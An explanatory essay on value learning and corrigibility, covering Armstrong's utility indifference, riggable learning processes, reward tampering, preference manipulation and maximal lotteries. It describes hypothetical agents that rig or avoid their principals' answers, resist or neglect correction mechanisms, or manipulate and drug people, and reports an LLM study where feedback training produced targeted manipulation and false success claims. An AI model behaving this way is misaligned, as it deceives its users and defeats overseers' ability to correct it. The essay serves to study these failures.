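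Armstrong agreed with the mathematics. In *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* he considers a child who wants to take a cookie and strongly suspects that its parents would forbid it. The child doesn't ask, and takes the cookie. It could be a perfectly good Bayesian agent with these utilities:

| What the child does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Leaves the cookie | 0 |
| Takes it without having heard that this is wrong | 1 |
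| Takes it after hearing that this is wrong | −1 |

If the child asks, it will hear "no", leave the cookie and get 0, whereas if it doesn't ask, it takes the cookie and gets 1. These utilities are consistent with the rules of probability, but Armstrong objects that they don't fit what we mean by learning values, because they make the wrongness of taking the cookie depend on whether the child asks. He thinks this is as odd as a rule under which taking cookies is wrong only if the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars.

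He also explained that the usual theorem doesn't protect such an agent because it covers only things that don't depend on the agent's decisions. An agent's choices now can't change its expected estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy had last year, but a sufficiently powerful agent could change its estimate for next year by building some. The child's learning rule makes right and wrong depend on the child's decisions in the same way. Conservation of expected ethics requires the agent to treat its values as independent of its decisions.

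One reader thought the cookie was a poor example because parents punish open disobedience more heavily than a failure to ask, so the child has a sensible reason not to ask. Armstrong agreed that the example was imperfect. We can fix it by supposing that the child cares about what its parents want. Taking a cookie they would forbid then has a utility of −1 whether or not they have said so, and a child that is sure they would forbid it leaves the cookie alone without asking.

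The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. An agent whose C(u) means "the principal wants *u*", and which treats her answers as evidence of what she wants, has no motive to avoid them. An agent whose C(u) means "the principal has said *u*" may have one, because it can affect what she says. Designers could easily build the second kind by accident, since a computer can check whether someone has typed "cake" into a box much more easily than what that person wants. In Armstrong's most extreme example, an act is bad for the agent only if some human says it is, so the agent could avoid learning that anything is bad by killing everyone.

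### Making the agent indifferent to changes in its values

Armstrong could not see how to build an agent that conserved expected ethics, so he proposed a cruder design he could specify. In 2010 he had suggested making an AI indifferent to whether someone switched it off, by adjusting its utility function so that both outcomes were worth the same to it. In 2015 he applied the idea to changes of values and called it value-change indifference. An agent built this way has no credences about which utility function is correct. It maximises one function, *u*, until it receives an authorised signal to maximise another, *v*.

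Before the signal, the agent maximises U = u + K, where K is a constant left over from earlier changes. When the signal arrives, U becomes

U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + K

Here u→v means that the signal gets through, and u→u means that some random process blocks it permanently. The designers make a block extremely unlikely, but it has to be possible so that the agent can work out what would have happened without the change. The first new term subtracts the utility the agent expects by its new values. The second adds the utility it would have expected by its old values if they had never changed, so the agent neither gains nor loses from the change.

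In cake or death, the agent would start with a *u* that counts half a unit for each cake and half for each death. If it keeps *u*, it will cause three deaths, so E(u | u→u) is 1.5. If it asks and hears "cake", it switches to counting cakes and makes one, and U is 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5. If it hears "death", it switches to counting deaths and causes three, and U is 3 − 3 + 1.5 = 1.5. The next table compares this agent with one whose values change only when it hears an answer and one that conserves expected ethics. Each cell gives the score for asking, then the score for not asking.

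| What the agent expects to hear | Changes only on hearing | Conserves expected ethics | Indifferent to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer, equally likely | 2, 1.5 | 2, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| "Cake" | 1, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| "Death" | 3, 1.5 | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Armstrong proved that an agent with this formula acts purely to maximise *u* before the change and *v* after it, and gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. It also has no preference about which new function it gets. If it could arrange to receive some easily satisfied *w* instead of *v*, the formula would subtract *w*'s higher expected utility, leaving the agent no better off. The agent is indifferent only to changes made through the authorised route, and will still resist any others.

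Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove a similar theorem for agents that collect rewards, and illustrate it with a robot at a concert. The robot is supposed to give wristbands to guests it judges old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A human checks one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if it judged that guest wrongly. It can expect about 0.50 per guest if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. If a correction cancels the reward it expects to earn at the bar, it goes back to judging guests by how old they look, and later serves whoever has a wristband.

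The agent knows that the signal will almost certainly get through, but the formula makes it behave as though each change were going to fail, because only the outcome in which the change fails affects its score. If the agent can gain 2 units of *u* now or 3 units next week, and it knows that its values will change tomorrow, it waits for the 3 and never gets them. In cake or death, the agent would throw away all its flour for the slightest gain before asking, because it plans to cause deaths if its values stay as they are. It then couldn't make a cake if the principal said "cake". Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and says that indifference requires this.

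The agent also has no reason to maintain the mechanism that changes its values. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analysed the problem of building an agent that cooperates with attempts to correct it. According to Armstrong's summary, their main objections to indifference are that the agent might let its updating mechanism fall apart or build other agents that lack it. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the agent would lose nothing by deleting the correction term. They suggest cancelling very slightly less than the full expected gain from the new reward, so that the agent has a small reason to keep the term.

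Later work has not settled whether designers can reliably make agents indifferent. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even to their own detriment. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved design problem. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a construction that works for nearly any goal. The agent can refuse changes to its goal without penalty. Its reward for each action is what it would expect to achieve by taking that action and refusing all changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them. It receives this reward when it chooses the action, and cares about no later reward. Hudson proves that the agent will accept changes and will otherwise achieve its original goal as well as it would have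 without the construction.

None of this gives the agent a reason to ask. Under Hudson's scheme, our agent would score 1.5 plus the bonus whether or not it asked its principal. Armstrong's indifferent agent scores 1.5 either way, so it would skip the question if asking lowered its utility by even 0.01, although the answer is worth 0.5. In *Learning values versus indifference*, he describes an agent with ordinary uncertainty about its values as having the opposite weakness. That agent wants to learn and to protect its means of learning, but it may also want to manipulate the answer. He tried to combine the two designs by adding a reward meant to remove the bias but keep the desire to learn, and couldn't get it to work.

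Designers could instead give an indifferent agent a fixed bonus for asking. Armstrong notes that this would upset the balance of the formula, though by an amount the designers could calculate. To set the bonus correctly, they would also have to work out for themselves how much each answer was worth. A bonus of 0.5 is right if the principal is equally likely to want cakes or deaths. But if there is a 99% chance that she wants cakes, the answer is worth only 0.03, and an agent offered 0.5 would give up far too much to hear it.

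## Can the agent get the answer it prefers by choosing whom to ask?

An agent willing to ask may still be able to choose whom it asks. In 2016 Armstrong described a world with 100 people called Happy Harry, who would all answer "cake", and one called Gory Gertrude, who would answer "death". Suppose the agent knows this, and its designers have told it to treat any answer it hears as correct. With our usual numbers, it scores 1 if it asks a Harry, because it then makes one cake, 1.5 if it asks nobody, and 3 if it asks Gertrude. So it asks Gertrude and causes three deaths.

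Making the agent ask someone at random would not solve the problem. With the current 101 people, its expected score would be only about 1.02, but Armstrong's agent also creates the next generation. Before it asks, it will create 1,000 more people, in any mix of Harrys and Gertrudes it likes. If it makes them all Gertrudes, its expected score rises to about 2.82. The agent gets the result it wants without lying to anyone or ignoring an answer.

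### One learning rule, three sets of beliefs

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem using the example of a child who wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either its mother or its father, and treats the answer as settling which is right. It has one candidate utility function (a "reward function" in the paper) for each career. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whichever parent the child asks.

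A learning process, in their terms, is a rule that takes everything the agent has done and observed and returns a credence for each candidate. It is riggable if the agent can change the result it expects by choosing a different policy. Let *h* be a complete history and π a policy. With two candidates, the process is unriggable if, for each candidate *u*, the sum

Σ_h P(h | π) × P(u | h)

is the same for every π, and stays the same for every way of continuing from any point the agent might reach. This is close to the first version of conservation of expected ethics.

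A process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the environment. An environment, written μ, covers how the world would respond to anything the agent might do, including what each parent would say if asked. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule gives every environment its own credences P(u | μ), and the agent's credence is always the average of these over the environments it still thinks possible:

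P(u | h) = Σ_μ P(u | μ) × P(μ | h)

Such an agent learns about values only by finding out which environment it is in.

The child's learning rule can be riggable, unriggable or uninfluenceable, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Expected credence in banker if it asks its mother | Expected credence in banker if it asks its father | The learning process is |
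|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the environment, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. If the child knows that they disagree, it learns nothing by asking. Instead, it chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask, in the same way that the agent in Armstrong's world chooses deaths by choosing to ask Gertrude.

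When the parents answer independently, the child can't change the expected result by choosing whom to ask, but its choice can still affect which utility function it learns. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the process were uninfluenceable, this environment would have a fixed credence in the banker function. A child that has heard "banker" from its mother is certain of the banker function and still thinks this environment possible, so the fixed credence would have to be 1. But it would also have to be 0, because a child that has heard "doctor" from its father thinks the same environment possible and is certain of the doctor function. The credence can't be both, so the process is influenceable.

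An agent may have good reasons to choose whom to ask. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, model an agent that can question several teachers who share one utility function but differ in reliability and in how much it costs to ask them. A teacher who compares items *i* and *j* picks *i* with probability

e^(β × u(i)) / (e^(β × u(i)) + e^(β × u(j)))

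where β measures the teacher's reliability. In one example, professors compare research papers, and a paper on applications is worth 8 while a theory paper is worth 1. A professor with a β of 0 answers at random. One with a β of 0.01 picks the applications paper about 52% of the time, and one with a β of 50 practically always picks it. The papers are worth the same whichever professor the agent asks, so it has no reason to pick a professor for the answer it would like to hear. In their tests, agents that chose when to ask and which teacher to ask did better than agents that asked on a fixed schedule or could not choose the teacher.

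An agent that modelled the Harrys and Gertrude this way would conclude that Gertrude was probably mistaken. But she may simply want something different, and Freedman and colleagues leave aside how to combine the wishes of teachers who really disagree.

### Doing worse under every candidate

A riggable agent may knowingly choose an act that is worse under every candidate utility function. For example, the child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor" may ask its mother even if doing so lowers the value of both functions by 1.

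| What the child does | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Asks its mother | 9 | 0 |
| Asks its father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But asking the mother makes the banker function correct, and asking the father makes the doctor function correct. The child therefore compares 9 for asking its mother with 1 for asking its father, and asks its mother.

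A commenter on an earlier post of Armstrong's, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, gave a more disturbing example. An agent can either ask a person whether to give them heroin or give it to them without asking, and its designers have made sure that asking scores higher under every candidate utility function. If the agent gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. The agent therefore compares 5 for giving the heroin with 1 for asking, and gives the heroin.

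The commenter wondered whether the agent could choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only afterwards. This would remove the motive in the heroin example. But the naive agent judges its options the same way, and in cake or death it refuses to ask. Someone replied in the thread that the current estimate also depends on what the agent has already done.

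Without the penalty for asking its mother, the child gives up no reward, because each utility function gives the same score whichever parent it asks. However, some relabelling would make the child give up reward. A relabelling keeps the learning rule but replaces the candidate utility functions with others, as if someone had attached the words "banker" and "doctor" to different functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling would make the agent give up reward, with certainty, under every candidate.

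The theorem's construction is simple when two acts, *a* and *b*, lead to different candidates. It replaces the candidate that *a* leads to with a function equal to 1 after *a* and 2 after *b*, and the candidate that *b* leads to with a function equal to −1 after *a* and 0 after *b*. Both functions are 1 unit higher after *b*. But the agent scores 1 if it chooses *a* and 0 if it chooses *b*, so it chooses *a*.

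If the learning process is unriggable, an agent that maximises its expected score never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate utility function. For each candidate, we can set a threshold that the better policy always exceeds and the worse one never reaches. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average mix of candidates, so the average threshold is the same for both. The better policy's expected score is above that average and the worse one's is below it, so the agent prefers the better policy.

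This guarantee covers only losses that are certain, and Armstrong's post explains why it shouldn't cover more. Suppose that asking and then obeying would raise the correct candidate's score from 0 to 1 and lower the other's to −2, and that each candidate is equally likely to be correct. Each candidate's expected score is then −0.5, compared with 0 if the agent does nothing. Yet the agent should ask, because whichever candidate is correct will score 1 instead of 0.

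### An unriggable agent can still reverse the answer

In another of the paper's examples, someone tosses a coin before a game of chess. If it lands heads, the agent plays white and its reward is 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets the opposite reward function. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. Its expected credence in each function is one half whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the functions and then loses.

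The agent gains from the swap because the coin determines both what it should want and what it can do. The same could happen in cake or death. Suppose the agent can make a cake only if its principal wants deaths, and can cause deaths only if she wants cakes. If it asks her honestly, it always scores 0. If it first rewires her to say the opposite of what she wants, as Armstrong's second robot did, its expected score is 2, and its expected credence in each candidate is still one half.

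Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, for any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected results and behaviour, as long as they can enlarge the set of environments and use new reward functions. For the child whose parents answer independently, the new process uses an equal mix of the banker and doctor functions if the parents would disagree, and 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function if both would say "banker". A child that hears "banker" from its mother thinks these two cases equally likely, and their average is the banker function.

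The converse is less reassuring than it sounds. The new process has the child count a medical career as a loss, which nobody suggested. It also leads to the same behaviour as the old process, so an agent with the uninfluenceable version of the chess process would still lose on purpose. Whether an uninfluenceable process is a good one depends on whether its rule connects facts to the right utility functions.

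### Experiments with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts next to a pile of money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father is one square to the west and the mother is two squares to the east. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer it hears fixes its reward function. If it asks neither, it gives each function a credence of one half. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both.

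The researchers compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent, for which the correct function is the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. Both agents learned by trial and error, using Q-learning, and the researchers repeated each set-up 1,000 times. They also scored the standard agent by the mother's answer, which they had stipulated was correct.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
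|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

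In the first row, the standard agent makes four extra moves to get an answer it already knows. Going straight to the money would have been better under both functions, so the agent also gives up reward under every candidate. In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor" but avoids hearing it. These are the two faults of the agent whose values change only when it hears an answer.

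The third row shows the effect of choosing whom to ask when the process is unriggable. The agent asks the father because he is nearer. Visiting him and then reaching the money or the stethoscope takes three moves, compared with five for the mother. Half the time the parents agree, and the agent earns an average of 5.2. The other half, it follows the wrong parent and loses only the 0.3 deducted for its moves, so its overall average is 2.45.

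The experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it, because the grid is small enough to work out the best policies by hand and the agents had the correct probability of each answer. The true score in the third row also depends on giving the mother authority. If the father had been the authority, the standard agent would have been right to ask him.

### What the principal would have said

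The counterfactual agent is an example of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If its designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence which function that is. If they tell it to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write one itself. But they can also tell it to maximise the function the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own function, but it would learn nothing from that about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

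The same approach can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, and the agent works out what its learning process would have concluded if it had followed that policy. Writing the default policy as π₀, each environment gets the credences

P(u | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(u | h)

These credences don't depend on what the agent actually does. In Armstrong's world of Harrys and Gertrude, the designers could have the agent go by what most of the 101 original people would have said if it had done nothing but poll them. Most would have said "cake", so the agent makes a cake and gains nothing by asking Gertrude or creating more people like her.

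Unlike the indifferent agents described earlier, this agent still has a reason to ask. If it doesn't know what its principal would have said, and an honest question would reveal that, the answer is worth the usual 0.5 in the cake or death example.

The remedy requires the designers to decide in advance what the default policy is, and to define what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent" in terms the agent can apply. Armstrong and colleagues add that any process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to choose between a process they can correct later and one the agent can't steer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

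### Changing what the principal wants

Koen Holtman, who also works on mathematical models of safe agents, objected that an uninfluenceable agent may still manipulate people. Suppose the agent is certain from the start that its reward function is the amount its teacher smiles. Nothing it does can change that certainty, so its learning process is uninfluenceable. But it has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Holtman liked the aim of defining safety properties mathematically but thought this definition was probably a dead end without further constraints.

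The definitions of riggable and uninfluenceable concern only how the agent settles on a utility function, and Holtman's agent causes harm after that. Many reasonable candidates depend partly on the principal's state of mind, so the problem is not limited to candidates nobody wants, such as one satisfied by drugged smiles. In cake or death, the principal may want the cake only because she expects to enjoy it. An agent that learned this without rigging the learning process could then change her tastes so that a stale biscuit would satisfy her.

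*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal diagrams to look for such incentives. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if a causal chain runs from the agent's decision through that thing to its reward. In Holtman's example, such a chain runs through the teacher's face. Holtman thought a solution would have to model the teacher's mind separately and remove the incentive to change it.

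*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) takes a similar approach. Designers mark some parts of the world as delicate and train the agent not to use them as a means to its ends. In one test, a person stands on the short path to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while the modified agent goes the long way round. The designers could also mark a person's preferences as delicate. The agent would then have no reason to change them on purpose, although it might still change them by accident.

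The problem is harder if manipulation actually changes what the principal wants, because her answer afterward is both honest and correct. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure 100. If the system adds up the scores as Bob gives them, converting him always produces the highest total over three or more steps.

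They compare eight objectives for an agent whose actions can change what a person wants. One, which resembles the counterfactual remedy, judges each moment by what the person would have wanted then if the system had done nothing. It protects Bob, who would have gone on disliking conspiracy theories. But it fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless his assistant encourages him, and if he became a poet he would hate it. Left alone, he would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now gives every moment a score of −10. This objective also prevents the system from helping people improve on what they would have wanted anyway, as some tutors and therapists are meant to do.

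Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious objective. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of wants the person could come to have. In Bob's case, no action meets this condition. They find that each of the eight objectives either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

Experiments with language models suggest that training can produce this sort of influence without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Most rewarded good advice, but as few as 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to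 identify those users from the information it had about them, and encouraged them while giving the others appropriate advice. It could not choose whom to ask, but like the agent that picks Gertrude, it exploited a small minority whose answers gave it a high score.

The remedies tested in the study helped only partly. When existing safety data was added to the training, the model scored better on safety tests but behaved almost as badly. Another remedy was to use a second model to filter out harmful conversations. In a setting where the chatbot's attempts to book tickets failed, this filtering stopped it from claiming that they had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. No real users took part, so the results don't measure how many people would reward a chatbot for harming them, but they do show that a chatbot can learn to cause harm even if few people would reward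 it.

These effects could also build up slowly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually shifts what its users want towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them.

An agent may be able to get the answer it prefers from one person, without a long campaign, by choosing how to word the question. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people often form preferences while answering a question, so asking is itself an intervention. In a classic experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the odds were identical. An agent that wanted its principal to accept the treatment could therefore tell her only the survival rate, without saying anything false. The counterfactual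 remedy doesn't settle which answer is right, because what she would have said depends on how the question would have been worded.

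## How does a maximal lottery choose between candidate utility functions?

An agent sometimes has to act without an answer, because its principal is out of reach or there is no time to ask. So far our agent has dealt with this by averaging over its candidate utility functions, which requires putting them on a common scale. A maximal lottery doesn't need a common scale. It is a probability mix of options chosen so that no other option or mix beats it more often than it loses to it. The idea comes from voting theory, where voters also have to choose without a common scale for how much each of them cares.

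### The voting rule

Suppose three colleagues rank three places to have lunch.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague 1 | Curry | Noodles | Pizza |
| Colleague 2 | Noodles | Pizza | Curry |
| Colleague 3 | Pizza | Curry | Noodles |

The margin of one option over another is the fraction of voters who prefer the first minus the fraction who prefer the second. Two of the three colleagues prefer curry to noodles, so the margin of curry over noodles is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The next table gives the margin of each row's option over each column's.

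| | Curry | Noodles | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Noodles | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Pizza | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Curry beats noodles, noodles beat pizza, and pizza beats curry, so wherever the colleagues go, two of them would have preferred the same alternative.

To find the maximal lottery, we can treat this table as a game in which two players each secretly pick an option. The first player wins the margin of her option over the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount. A player who always picks curry will lose to one who picks pizza, so it is safer to pick at random, as in rock, paper, scissors.

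In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers any game with finitely many options in which one player wins what the other loses. There is always some average amount that the first player can guarantee by mixing her options well, and that the second player can stop her from exceeding. Here the players have the same options, and swapping their picks only changes the sign of the margin, so neither can have an advantage and the amount must be 0. This means there is always a mix, choosing each option *x* with some probability p(x), such that for every option *y*

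Σ_x p(x) × M(x, y) ≥ 0

where M(x, y) is the margin of *x* over *y*. Any such mix is a maximal lottery. For lunch, the condition against curry requires pizza to be at least as likely as noodles. The condition against noodles requires curry to be at least as likely as pizza, and the condition against pizza requires noodles to be at least as likely as curry. All three can hold only if each option has a probability of one third.

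A maximal lottery gives the options in a cycle unequal probabilities if their margins of victory are unequal. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives the example of 100 delegates choosing between four budgets. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D loses to both A and C by 80. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A and B get 1/6 each and C gets 2/3. D gets zero, although ten delegates like it best. Instead of drawing lots, the delegates can blend the three budgets in these proportions.

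If one option beats every other, the maximal lottery always chooses it, because any mix that sometimes picks something else loses to it on average. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites evidence that most real political elections have a Condorcet winner, so the rule would seldom choose their winners at random.

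Germain Kreweras proposed the rule in 1965, in a version that counted only which option won each pair. Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 and allowed the margin of victory to count too. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since reinvented it independently.

### Candidate utility functions as voters

*Maximal lotteries for value learning*, a blog post, applies the rule to an agent that is unsure what its principal wants. The candidate utility functions are the voters, each weighted by the agent's credence in it, and the policies are the options. The margin of one policy over another is therefore the agent's credence that the first does better minus its credence that the first does worse.

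In the post's example, Ann asks a robot called Bob to buy her favourite fruit. Bob knows that she likes only apples, only bananas or only oranges, and gives each a credence of one third. He can't ask her which. His money will buy ten pieces of one fruit or a basket with one of each.

| What Bob buys | Utility if Ann likes apples | Utility if Ann likes bananas | Utility if Ann likes oranges | Expected utility |
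|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten apples | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 |
| Ten bananas | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10/3 |
| Ten oranges | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10/3 |
| The basket | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the post, Bob imagines a rival robot, Carl, who shops for Ann in an otherwise identical world. The robot whose purchase scores higher on Ann's real utility function wins, and a coin flip settles ties. If Bob buys the basket and Carl buys ten apples, Bob wins unless Ann likes apples, so he wins with probability 2/3. The same is true if Carl buys bananas or oranges. Because the basket beats every other option, the maximal lottery chooses it with probability 1, even though its expected utility is less than a third of the others'.

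Bob would still buy the basket if his money could buy a thousand apples instead of ten, because the rule counts how often a policy wins, not by how much. He would switch to a single fruit only if his credence that Ann likes it rose above one half. If he maximised expected utility with equal credences, he would buy the basket only if his money could buy fewer than three pieces of a single fruit.

In cake or death, making the cake is better if the cake candidate is correct, and causing three deaths is better if the death candidate is. At even credences the margin between these options is 0, so making the cake, causing the deaths and choosing between them at random with any odds are all maximal lotteries. The rule therefore doesn't determine what the agent should do. Averaging favours the deaths, but only because the agent can cause three deaths and make just one cake.

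More generally, if *p* is the agent's credence in the cake candidate, the margin of the cake over the deaths is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The agent therefore makes the cake whenever *p*, its credence in the cake candidate, is above one half, while an agent that averages does so only when *p* is above three quarters. If *p* is 0.6, an agent using the maximal lottery makes the cake and an agent that averages causes the deaths. But the maximal lottery isn't safer in general. If an agent using it could make a million cakes or cause one death, and *p* were 0.49, it would cause the death.

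### When the agent knows the utility function

The rule ignores the size of gains even when the agent has no doubt about what its principal wants. Suppose the principal's utility is simply her wealth, and the agent can get her $10 for certain or a 10% chance of $1,000. The gamble is worth $100 on average, but the $10 leaves her richer nine times out of ten, so the agent takes the $10.

Ordinary caution doesn't explain this, because the same agent prefers a 60% chance of $101 to a certain $100. Now suppose the principal gets the chosen prospect only if a coin lands heads. The agent must then choose between a 30% chance of $101 and a 50% chance of $100. The first does better with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the agent's preference reverses. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says the coin toss should not change the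 agent's preference.

The agent's preferences can even run in a circle, as they do in an example like this one from Brandl and Brandt:

- $2 for certain beats a 40% chance of $4 and otherwise $1, by 60% to 40%.
- That gamble beats a 60% chance of $3 and otherwise $1, by 40% to 36%.
- The second gamble beats $2 for certain, by 60% to 40%.

Brandl and Brandt don't think this makes the rule irrational. An agent that can choose any mix of the three has a best mix, and after choosing it, the agent has no reason to trade that mix for anything else.

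*Maximal lotteries for value learning* defends the failure of independence by pointing out that the agent's real goal is to win, and the principal's utility is only a means to that. This explains the behaviour, but it doesn't give the principal a reason to want such an agent. The post also considers comparing policies by their expected utility instead of their outcomes, using either the agent's beliefs or Ann's. Using the agent's beliefs gives the agent a reason to delude itself that its plans are good, while using Ann's gives it a reason to deceive her.

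Repetition helps with some of this, because luck evens out when the agent faces the same gamble many times, and the winning policy approaches the one with the highest expected utility. But repetition doesn't even out uncertainty about Ann's taste, which stays the same from week to week. Suppose Bob shops for her for 30 weeks and never learns which fruit she eats. If he buys each fruit for ten weeks, she gets 100 pieces of her favourite, compared with 30 from baskets, so this schedule beats baskets under every candidate. But Carl can beat Bob's schedule under two of the three candidates by taking two weeks from one fruit and giving one to each of the others. He can beat any schedule in a similar way, so the maximal lottery has to choose among schedules at random. Cake or death at even credences remains a tie however often the agent faces it.

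### Do the axioms hold for hypotheses about one person?

Theorists justify voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that any good rule should meet. Brandl and colleagues proved that, given some background conditions, only maximal lotteries satisfy a particular pair of axioms, and that no rule that avoids chance can satisfy both. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves the result again for elections with a finite number of voters. The axioms were meant for people who disagree, but candidate utility functions are competing hypotheses about one person, and at most one of them is correct.

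*Population-consistency* says that if two separate groups of voters would each accept a lottery, they should also accept it when they vote together. This condition is at least as convincing for hypotheses as for people. If Bob would buy the basket knowing that Ann grew up on a farm, and would also buy it knowing that she didn't, he should buy it without knowing. Averaging also satisfies the condition, so it gives no reason to prefer a maximal lottery over averaging.

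*Composition-consistency* concerns groups of variants, which are options that every voter ranks with no other option in between. Adding another variant to a group should not change the probability of any option outside it. The group's probability should be divided among the variants as it would be if they were the only options. This is hard to deny when the variants are exact copies. For example, an agent shouldn't become more likely to bake a cake because it has found a second, equally good tin.

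But the axiom depends only on rankings. Suppose our agent could also cause a million deaths. Both candidates rank this option directly next to causing three deaths, so the axiom treats the two as variants of one option. At a credence of 0.6 in the cake candidate, the maximal lottery selects making the cake whether or not the million deaths are available. People who worry about agents chasing small chances of enormous utility may like this result. Still, the axiom can't justify ignoring the stakes, because it assumes that they don't matter.

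The rule can also treat two nearly identical options very differently. Suppose Ann is equally likely to like only apples or only bananas. Ten apples and a banana beat one apple and a banana, because they are better if she likes apples and equally good if she likes bananas. Now the shop offers one apple and a slightly bigger banana. This is better than ten apples and a banana if she likes bananas and worse if she likes apples. Since both are equally likely, the two options tie, and Bob may buy either.

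Brandl and Brandt's 2026 paper also singles out the rule in another way. It weakens composition-consistency to cover only the options outside the group, and adds the condition that the rule must accept any option that no other option beats. In an election, this added condition respects majorities, and 60 voters have a fair complaint if 40 others overrule them. But suppose a carer is 60% sure that a patient slightly prefers lamb to fish, and 40% sure that the patient's religion forbids lamb. A maximal lottery selects lamb. Serving fish instead would wrong nobody, and is probably what the patient would want a carer in doubt to do.

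The 2017 paper starts from Kenneth Arrow's famous theorem about collective rankings. Arrow showed that with three or more options, only a dictatorship can always produce a consistent collective ranking that meets two conditions:

- *Pareto optimality*: if some voters prefer one option to another and nobody prefers the reverse, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's preferences among some options depend only on the voters' preferences among those options.

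Brandl and Brandt allow mixtures of options and let the group's preferences be cyclic. If the method for combining preferences must also treat all voters alike, only one method remains, and its best option is always a maximal lottery.

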